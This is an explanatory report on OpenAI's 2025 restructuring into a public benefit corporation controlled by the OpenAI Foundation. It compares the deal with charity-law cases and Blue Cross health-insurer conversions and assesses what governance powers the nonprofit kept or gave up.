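# OpenAI's restructuring as a precedent for governing mission-driven AI developers

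## What OpenAI changed in October 2025 and the legal forms involved

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it completed a recapitalization in which investors and employees exchanged profit-capped interests for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The original charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint that company's directors and received about a quarter of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the exchange in court, but they agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and governance.

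According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the two officials aimed to make sure the public interest was protected, not to stop the new structure. OpenAI's case drew attention well beyond charity lawyers because other AI developers also have mission structures, which are legal arrangements (a charity, a trust, a special class of share) meant to hold a company to a purpose other than profit. Since OpenAI's structure could change this much, people had reason to ask how easily the others could be changed.

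### The charity of 2015

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. A nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it cannot hand out profits to the people who run it. The founders' stated goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make a financial return. OpenAI (2015) reported that its funders had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024), in a later history of its structure, put the cash donations at $137 million.

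The legally important text is the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that OpenAI's incorporator signed in Delaware three days before the announcement. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities. The certificate states the organization's charitable purpose, to which a nonprofit's assets are legally tied. In 2015 that purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it dissolved, whatever remained after its debts had to go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

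The wording has since changed. The 2015 certificate does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The familiar mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is a rephrasing that OpenAI dates to around 2019. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) nonetheless gives it as the 2015 mission. By the time of the restructuring, the certificate contained the newer wording, which was the subject of the dispute.

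Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with loyalty and care for someone else's interests. In an ordinary company, directors in practice owe these duties to the stockholders. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe them to the organization, its mission and the public it exists to benefit, as the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI set out in their October 2025 agreement.

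A duty to the public needs someone to enforce it. Stockholders who think their directors have betrayed them can vote the directors out or sue. OpenAI's nonprofit had no stock, and under the bylaws in the 2017 filing the directors elected and removed directors, so nobody else had a vote. In American law, the job of overseeing such boards falls mainly to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice identified in this case as "all of humanity". In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a statute makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those that nonprofits from other states hold there. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore came under the supervision of two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings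 of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

### The capped-profit subsidiary of 2019

Donations did not cover the cost of computing power, so on 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance. The maximum was 100 times the investment in the first round, and OpenAI expected it to be lower in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

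The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter, a statement of principles for pursuing the mission, came before their returns. The company raised over $100 million in its first round, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

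In January 2024, before anyone had proposed replacing the arrangement, the consumer group Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate whether the nonprofit should be dissolved, arguing that the subsidiary had come to control its parent. According to *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI's Restructuring* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the group's evidence was Altman's return as chief executive after a brief ouster.

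### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. The new company would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in the company, hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted the change so that it could raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. It now expected to need far more, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

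A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware created the form in August 2013. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) notes that directors had traditionally owed a duty to maximize value for stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

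That obligation is looser than it sounds. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the result. Members of the public who stand to gain from the stated benefit have no claim against the directors on that account. A suit to enforce the balancing requirement must come from stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, which at OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 meant a holding of about $10 billion. (For a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough.)

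So the December plan would have moved AI development from a duty to the public that attorneys general could enforce to a balancing duty that only large stockholders could enforce in court. This was the central complaint of Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees sent to the two attorneys general in April 2025. The text of the statute supports the letter's account of how the two duties differ. The nonprofit would have remained a charity under state supervision, but the states would have been supervising a shareholder and grant-maker that no longer controlled the technology.

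Both states were already reviewing the plan, and Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news that a conversion was coming. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, though the business would still become a PBC. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general, and Jennings's office likewise credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both OpenAI and the attorneys general had reasons to give that account. OpenAI also faced a public campaign and a lawsuit from Musk, who had left the board in 2018, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

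Despite the reversal, OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to employees published the same day, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Everyone would now hold ordinary stock. Much of the later argument about whether the public won or lost depends on whether people focus on the reversal or the removal of the caps, both of which were part of the May announcement.

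### The closing on 28 October 2025

The agreement between Bonta's office and OpenAI is dated 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Microsoft consented in return for a stake and revised partnership terms. That same day, the chair of OpenAI's board announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the recapitalization was complete.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, ownership at closing stood as follows.

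| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

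The Foundation controls the Group despite holding only 26% of it, because it also owns a separate class of stock, Class N, that carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. Selling new shares to investors can therefore reduce the Foundation's percentage without affecting its power over the board.

The extent of that power in practice was disputed from the first day. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so disciplining the company's directors would mostly mean disciplining themselves. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The states sought to address this concern through their conditions, which include a safety committee that belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release.

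OpenAI thus keeps a PBC under the control of a charity. Another way to control a PBC, which OpenAI did not use, is through a purpose trust. Its trustees manage property to achieve an aim, which need not be charitable, rather than for named people as in an ordinary trust. Delaware's statute, amended in 2025, accepts any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. The best-known example in AI is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI and itself a PBC. The trust holds a special class of shares whose only real power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The shares resemble OpenAI's Class N, but the Foundation is a charity with assets that the law ties to its purpose, while the trust has votes and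 almost no money.

### Precedent as ruling and precedent as example

Lawyers use "precedent" for a court's decision on a point of law that lower courts in the same hierarchy must follow in later cases. Outside the courts, the word refers more loosely to an earlier case that people cite, copy or try to avoid repeating.

The recapitalization is hardly a precedent in the first sense, because no court approved it. Delaware issued a statement that it did not object. California signed a contract with a paragraph headed "No impact on any other case", under which its terms apply only to the two parties and settle nobody's rights in any other transaction. Bonta or a successor could oppose an identical proposal from another charity. A judge came closest to the question in March 2025, when a federal court refused Musk's request to block the conversion while his lawsuit went on, but that refusal was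 not a finding that the plan was lawful. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* adds that the judge thought she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing (the legal right to bring the claim).

On the day the deal closed, Delaware's Senator Chris Coons presented it as a credit to the state, saying in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that it "reinforces Delaware's position at the forefront of corporate governance". Nobody has to treat the deal as a precedent, but officials who have accepted one set of terms may find it awkward to demand much more from the next applicant, whose lawyers will certainly have read the documents.

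Boards and their advisers may look to OpenAI's restructuring to see what charity law lets them do with assets tied to a purpose. Other nonprofits can use its price and terms as a starting point when they bargain with investors or regulators. Donors and competitors can learn from the surrounding lawsuits who may sue, and attorneys general can apply the methods they used on OpenAI to other companies. Legislators may write new rules where they think the old ones failed. Other developers can copy the structure or avoid it, and lawyers can try to draft commitments that are harder to undo.

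With all of these there is a risk of crediting OpenAI with things that merely came afterward, most obviously with the PBC. When Altman defended the choice of a PBC in May 2025, he called it the standard form for AGI labs and named Anthropic and X.ai, Musk's AI company, as users of it. OpenAI was following its competitors in choosing that form, and a developer that has become a PBC since then may have been following them too.

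## How charity law ties assets to a purpose, and what happened when health insurers converted

When a charity transfers its business to a for-profit company, American law can protect the value of the business, the purpose that value must serve, and the charity's control over the activity. A fair price preserves the value, and the purpose may survive if the charity spends the proceeds on its original cause. But the charity no longer controls the business, whatever the price. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left its nonprofit with fairly valued shares but no control, so it mattered which of these protections the law requires.

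### Money, purpose and control

A purely charitable corporation holds everything it owns in trust for the purposes in its founding documents, even if donors never specified what their gifts were for. A California appeals court restated that rule in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) and applied it to a deal that somewhat resembles OpenAI's.

Queen of Angels was a nonprofit that had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a guaranteed rent of $800,000 a year that rose to $1 million after two years. The board meant to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in other parts of the city. The state's attorney general objected. Kaus accepted that the clinics would be a good use of charitable money, and that the corporation's articles were broad enough to let it run some. He ruled against the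 plan anyway, because the articles, the corporation's name, its tax filings and more than 40 years of practice all indicated that its primary purpose was to run a hospital. The charity could keep its assets if it kept running the hospital, but if it gave the hospital up, it had to pass them to successors under its articles.

The court ruled against the lease even though the building would presumably have stayed a hospital under its new operator and the charity would have gone on helping the sick. The ruling did not depend on whether the rent was fair.

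In the same case, the board had agreed to pay $200 a month to every sister over 70 in the religious order that staffed the hospital, whether or not she had ever worked there. The payments were meant to settle a $16 million claim for past services, which none of the directors had heard of before June 1971. Kaus upheld the trial judge's finding that the claim had no reasonable basis, so the pensions, initially about $310,000 a year, would have diverted charitable assets.

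Kaus relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision. Three trustees of an osteopathic college with more than $1.5 million in assets had sued to stop the other 23 from turning it into a conventional medical school. Justice Traynor's opinion let the suit go ahead. The issue was whether the college's articles authorized the change, and nobody had suggested that conventional medicine was a worse thing to teach.

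A charity's purpose can include serving a particular place. According to Consumer Reports' *Keeping the Trust* (2013), South Dakota's Supreme Court ruled in a 2003 case involving the hospital chain Banner Health that the proceeds from selling a nonprofit hospital must stay with the community that built it, even if the buyer is another nonprofit.

### The steps of a transfer

The board must first decide that the deal serves the charity's purpose, which is a harder test than whether the price is good. For Delaware, the open letter Not for Private Gain relies on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the state's supreme court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The letter adds that approval by disinterested directors cannot validate a transaction that clearly threatens the purpose.

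Directors with a financial interest face closer scrutiny. According to California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, the law presumes that a self-dealing transaction harms the charity unless the board first takes specific steps to ensure it is fair. A board can protect itself by asking the attorney general to approve the deal. Without that approval, anyone with the right to sue has two years to do so after the attorney general receives written notice of the deal.

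Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires a charity to notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75% of the charity's assets, by book value or market value. It treats linked transactions as one, so a charity cannot avoid giving notice by selling its assets in pieces.

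A sale requires notice but not consent, so an attorney general who dislikes it has to persuade the board or go to court. The rule is stricter when the charity itself wants to become a business company or merge with one. It then needs the attorney general's written consent, and to convert it must certify that all its charitable assets will go to another charity. (Confusingly, California's term for an ordinary charity of this kind is "public benefit corporation", which in Delaware means a for-profit company.)

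The review is mostly about price and who gains. In a large conversion, the attorney general usually asks for an independent valuation. If anyone affiliated with the charity stands to benefit, the filing must disclose the price, the estimated market value, the other options the board considered, and why it rejected them.

California goes further with hospitals and nursing homes, where the attorney general can refuse consent to a transfer or attach conditions. Officials hold a public meeting, and for larger hospitals they hire an expert to assess the effect on local care. The conditions often require the buyer to keep emergency rooms open and continue treating patients who cannot pay. Of California's rules on transfers, these come closest to protecting an activity after a charity has given it up.

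A charity usually needs a court's approval to put its existing assets to a different purpose. Amending its articles does not by itself change the purpose of property it already holds in trust. A judge can redirect that property under a doctrine called *cy pres* (roughly, "as near as possible"), normally only if the original purpose has become impossible or impractical. California charities can ask the attorney general in advance whether the office would oppose an amendment as a breach of trust, and the office tries to answer within 60 days.

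Delaware's general rules require less oversight. Section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, lets any corporation, including one without stock, sell all its assets on terms its board thinks best. Members who can vote for the board must approve the sale at a meeting with 20 days' notice, but the section does not require the corporation to notify the attorney general. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* likewise lists no rule on notice or review of a charity's asset sale.

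Delaware, however, is strict about a charity changing its own form. Section 266 of the Delaware Code does not authorize a charity to convert into another kind of entity if it would lose its charitable status, and section 363 bars a nonprofit from merging with a public benefit corporation.

| Transaction | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of substantially all assets | 20 days' notice to the attorney general | Vote of any members who elect the board; no notice to the attorney general under section 271 |
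| Charity becomes a business company | Attorney general's written consent; assets go to another charity | No authority under section 266 if charitable status would be lost |
| Charity merges with a for-profit | Attorney general's written consent | Barred if the other company is a PBC |
| Hospital passes to a for-profit | Attorney general's consent, often with conditions | 180 days' notice and a special procedure; most such deals barred until July 2028 |

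California's notice and consent requirements cover charities formed in California, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's limits on conversion and merger did apply to it, but OpenAI proposed to restructure the nonprofit's subsidiary, not to convert or merge the nonprofit itself. No statute required OpenAI to get Bonta's and Jennings's consent, so they had to rely mainly on their general power to protect charitable assets, backed by the threat of a lawsuit.

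### Blue Cross of California

Thirty years earlier, Blue Cross of California had also worked through a subsidiary. Blue Cross plans began as charitable insurers meant to make health care affordable, as Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013) recounts. In 1993 the California plan moved most of its assets into a for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold a minority of the shares to the public. The sale raised $517 million for the nonprofit, according to the encyclopedia entry *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. A nonprofit that converted would normally have had to give its full value to a charitable foundation, but Blue Cross had not itself converted, and state regulators approved the deal without requiring anything in return.

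The Department of Corporations changed its mind the next year and decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross offered to give $100 million to a foundation, but Gary Mendoza, the commissioner whose approval it needed to convert, rejected the offer. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, he did so because the amount was far below the value the company had built up through its charitable status.

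By February 1996 the regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, as the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a state-by-state review by a health advocacy group, puts the final sum at over $3.2 billion, or 32 times the first offer. The money went to two new grant-makers, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. (The Los Angeles Business Journal gave their starting endowments as $900 million and $2.1 billion, which comes to slightly less. Part of the payment was in shares, so the total may depend on the day.)

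The regulators hired consultants to advise on the foundations' mission and governance as well as the company's value. A group of executive search firms helped choose the Endowment's board. The attorney general's office also set a minimum level of spending for the Endowment, which at one point required it to spend at least another $150 million over three years.

The settlement left the insurer outside charitable control. WellPoint continued as an ordinary listed company and in 2004 merged with Anthem, another insurer that had bought Blue Cross plans. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthem, WellPoint Merger Is Complete* reported a price of $21 billion and a combined membership of 28 million. Consumer advocates were furious about the executives' bonuses, but the company was by then a for-profit business.

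### Other states and their new laws

Gray (2003), in *The Milbank Quarterly*, counted Blue Cross conversions in more than a dozen states and refusals in Maryland and Kansas. How much the public received depended heavily on outside pressure. In Connecticut, regulators approved the Blue Cross plan's merger with Anthem in 1997, and it took lawsuits by a special attorney general, the state comptroller and advocacy groups to obtain about $41 million for a foundation two years later. In Colorado, Anthem first promised at least $100 million, then paid $155 million after other bidders appeared. Consumer groups argued that the plan was worth $160 million because Anthem had offered that much if the plan would stop talking to rivals, but they lost on appeal.

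A proposed deal in Delaware more closely resembled OpenAI's December 2024 plan. In 1996, New Jersey's Blue Cross proposed to buy the for-profit subsidiary that held all of Delaware Blue Cross's operations. The Delaware nonprofit would have kept $103 million, changed its name to the Center for HealthCare Economics, and published comparisons of health services. Delaware's insurance department put the deal on hold over both the price and what the money would fund, and the two insurers called it off in April 1997.

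The next attempted conversion led to legislation. In January 2002 CareFirst, a holding company for the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., applied to become a for-profit and merge with WellPoint, the company that resulted from the California conversion. Delaware's attorney general and governor each proposed a bill to govern such conversions. Neither passed that year, but a consumer coalition supported a similar bill in 2003. Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the deal in March 2003, and the state's legislature passed a law that included a moratorium on conversion.

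Delaware eventually enacted a statute on these conversions. The Delaware Code's *Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversions* requires a nonprofit hospital, nursing home or health insurer to give the attorney general 180 days' notice before converting. Sales count as conversions, and so do transfers of control and changes that leave most of the nonprofit's directors affiliated with a for-profit company. The attorney general works out how much of the organization's value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, must approve the figure. That value goes to a new foundation for the state's unmet health needs. Nobody who was a director, officer or manager of the old nonprofit may help run the foundation, and the foundation may not make grants that benefit the company.

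In 2026 Delaware went further and barred for-profit takeovers of nonprofit acute care hospitals until July 2028. The law came after OpenAI's recapitalization, but nothing in its text connects it to OpenAI.

California has required the attorney general's consent to transfers of health facilities since 1996, according to the California Corporations Code. The Blue Cross settlement came the same year, but it did not necessarily lead to the requirement, which doesn't cover insurers. The link is much clearer in Delaware, where rumors of the CareFirst deal prompted the bills.

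The new foundations' spending is the easiest effect of the conversions to measure. Federal law requires them to distribute 5% of their endowments each year, including administrative costs, and Managed Care's *Health plan foundations* put the total at about $450 million a year. That would imply endowments of around $9 billion. But the spending figure doesn't show whether the converted insurers raised their premiums or covered fewer people, so it is hard to tell whether the public benefited overall.

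### How far the analogy reaches

Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, argued for over a year that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported that the precedent for this approach was Blue Cross.

The comparison is strong on the financial questions. Both organizations moved a charity's business into a subsidiary that outside investors could buy into, and both could point out that the charity itself had not converted. Blue Cross also shows that a first offer can be far too low and that regulators can reopen a deal they have already approved. But Mendoza was in a stronger position than Bonta or Jennings because the insurer needed his consent. His valuation was also easier because WellPoint's shares traded on a stock exchange, so anyone could estimate what 80% of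 them was worth. OpenAI was private, and neither the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps nor its control of the company had a market price. *Not for Private Gain* objected that the December plan put no dollar value on control.

The analogy between OpenAI and the health insurers is weaker when it comes to charitable purpose. A charity that exists to improve access to health care can sell an insurer and use the money to pay for clinics. The California Endowment still funds health work in the state with more than $3 billion in assets. But OpenAI's mission for AGI depends on how a few companies build and release the technology. The letter argued that no sale price could buy back the influence the nonprofit already had. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

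That contrast is slightly oversimplified, since running an insurer is also an activity. WellPoint had 7.5 million members in California after the Anthem merger, and a foundation's grants do not replace a nonprofit that sells those people insurance. It may seem odd that California let an insurer replace its insurance business with grants when Kaus would not let a hospital charity replace its hospital with clinics.

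The two outcomes are easier to reconcile in light of the choice Kaus gave Queen of Angels, which was to run the hospital or give up the assets. Blue Cross gave up all its assets to new foundations and continued as an insurer without claiming to be a charity. OpenAI's December plan looks more like the lease, because the same nonprofit would have given up control of the technology and kept the value of that control for other charitable work. Kaus's reasoning would not allow it to do both if controlling the technology was part of its primary purpose.

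Whether OpenAI's nonprofit was bound to keep a laboratory is open to argument. Queen of Angels' articles required it to operate a hospital. OpenAI's certificate, as the letter cites it from an April 2020 amendment, does not require the nonprofit to build or control anything. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that the goal was not to be the ones to build AGI but to make sure it goes well. The letter's signatories quote this to show that commercial success comes second to the mission, but the same words would help a lawyer argue that the nonprofit could pursue its mission without a laboratory. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, similarly wrote that so broad a mission could presumably accommodate any number of activities and structures.

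The critics have a good answer in OpenAI's own conduct. Kaus looked at what the hospital had told tax authorities and donors, and Altman told Congress in May 2023 that nonprofit control helped keep OpenAI focused on its mission. A Delaware judge might not consider such evidence, because, according to the letter, courts there look beyond a certificate's text only if the text is ambiguous. On the whole, the critics seem to have had the stronger argument about the December plan, because grants for health care and education have little to do with AGI on any reading. A plan that gave up control but spent every dollar on AI safety would have been much harder to attack.

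The two campaigns also wanted different things. An independent charity with OpenAI's full value and no vote would have satisfied the Blue Cross precedent, but not the people who wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. The October 2025 deal kept the nonprofit formally in charge but did not make it independent. If the nonprofit were the foundation of a converted health insurer, Delaware's statute would prohibit the overlap between its board and the company's.

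## What OpenAI gave up, kept and paid to leave its old structure

The October 2025 deal removed the limits on OpenAI investors' profits and most of the nonprofit's say over the business. The nonprofit received stock worth about $130 billion and kept some powers that the December 2024 plan would have taken from it. OpenAI found its financial commitments fairly easy to undo, but the nonprofit's right to appoint the board much harder.

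### The three versions compared

The organizers of the open letter against the December plan published a comparison a few weeks after the deal closed, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They had opposed the restructuring for months and had little reason to present the result favorably, though they may have wanted to show that their campaign had achieved something. The table draws on their comparison and on the text of OpenAI's agreement with California.

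| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit caps | Investors' returns capped | Ordinary stock; OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that the caps would go | No caps |
| Mission before profit | Yes, in every decision | No; directors would balance the two | Only on safety and security |
| Control of the business | Nonprofit managed it through a company it wholly owned | A minority shareholder's votes | Nonprofit appoints directors, can remove them and can veto some decisions |
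| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | Not reserved |
| Promise to stop competing and assist another project | Yes, in the Charter | Not mentioned | Still in the published Charter, but not in the company's certificate |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, according to a 2023 report, plus all profit above the caps | A reported $30 billion | 26%, valued at about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

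The outcome is better for the nonprofit than the December plan on four of these points, but no better on the profit caps or AGI. Only the nonprofit's shareholding has grown since 2019.

OpenAI kept its mission but narrowed the mission's priority over profit. The subsidiary's old operating agreement put the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit" in all of the company's decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the rule in the new certificate of incorporation. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. On all other issues, they balance interests as directors of any PBC do. The coalition regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

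OpenAI stopped reserving AGI for its nonprofit altogether. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. OpenAI could therefore have kept AGI off the market if that served humanity best. Microsoft's revised terms no longer exclude AGI. The coalition called this a "poignant loss", but accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with plans to list the company on a stock exchange.

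The Charter is harder to classify as kept or given up. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. According to the coalition, the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the state's key concessions. California's wording is weaker, requiring the company to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". The coalition noted that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate. In September 2026 the promise was still on OpenAI's website, though Not For Private Gain (2026) found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards it.

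### How the nonprofit's control narrowed

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit owned a company, OpenAI GP LLC, that had the power to manage the business, so the nonprofit's board could in principle decide anything the business did. Now the nonprofit has control as a shareholder does, by choosing the directors who run the business. In a May 2025 letter to both attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

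In the letter, the campaigners also explained why the nonprofit's power to choose directors might not be enough. A PBC director appointed by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance profit and mission as one elected by investors. If the nonprofit fires a director for putting profit first, the replacement faces the same circumstances and law, and may have to make the same choice. The campaigners therefore asked the states to make the mission the directors' primary duty in the certificate. They got this for safety and security, where that duty probably matters more than the power to appoint directors.

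Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them. The coalition cites Article V of the certificate, under which a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can also remove a director. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than one third of the board in any twelve months. California's agreement is consistent with this, since it uses "sole" for the power to appoint but not for the power to remove. Early accounts in Obsolete and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* wrongly reported that the nonprofit would have sole authority over both.

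OpenAI had been careful about the same distinction in May. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta from its outside lawyers, promised the nonprofit "sole power to appoint" directors and the power to remove them "at any time, for any reason", but did not promise that only the nonprofit could remove them.

Investors' power to remove directors depends on the size of the nonprofit's stake. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, and each share carries one vote, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining stock to reach two thirds. At the ownership percentages on closing day, they could not do it without Microsoft. If later share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need less than 80% of the remaining stock. That would make it easier for investors to remove a director they find too cautious, but the Foundation would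 still appoint the replacement.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit, sell itself or its material assets, or create new stock that votes on directors, according to the certificate provisions quoted in California's agreement. These vetoes keep other shareholders from outmaneuvering the Foundation. They last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give those up.

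Dismissing the chief executive has become harder too. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman directly, needing only a simple majority. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to approve dismissing the chief executive. The analysis comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, OpenAI's opponent in court. If Schizer is right, a nonprofit board that wanted a new chief executive would first have to persuade the company's directors or replace enough of them. The campaigners had asked in May for the nonprofit to have the power to fire executives itself.

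### The price

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported discussions about giving the nonprofit a stake of about $30 billion. The coalition calculated that this was 9% or 19% of OpenAI, depending on which of two valuations was used. The final stake was 26%, or about $130 billion.

The difference came from both the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation, which was Obsolete's explanation, and an increase in the nonprofit's share of the company. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, the stake reported in January would have been worth only $45 billion to $95 billion.

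The warrant adds to the price only if the share value rises tenfold, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it would bring. The coalition worried about the incentive this creates, because the Foundation is supposed to slow the company down when safety requires it but now holds an asset that pays only if the company grows very fast. By September 2026 the Foundation's shares were worth close to $200 billion.

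### Eighteen months of bargaining

The negotiations lasted 18 months, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI. That fits a May 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganization for the past year. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction only on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the agreement, so most of the negotiations must have taken place before that notice.

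OpenAI mainly argued that it needed the money. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". This is the best-documented part of the bargaining, although the source is OpenAI itself, which was trying to persuade its regulator. The sums come from the press. *'Catastrophic' Stakes* (Ticong, 2025) reported that $19 billion of investment was at stake, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. Obsolete wrote that investors could have asked for $26.6 billion back, and that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the restructuring went through.

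Some people doubted that OpenAI needed the change. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. OpenAI had also agreed to its investors' conditions before it had the states' consent, so it had helped create the deadline that it then presented to the attorneys general.

The threat to leave California is much less certain. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives had discussed relocating, which the paper described as a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. On the day the deal closed, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier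 that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued".

Whether or not anyone made the threat, the company's location became part of the bargain. The first term of California's agreement keeps both headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. Moving could have hurt California's economy and made it easier to contest Bonta's claim to supervise the nonprofit, though OpenAI, as a Delaware corporation, would still have been under Jennings's oversight.

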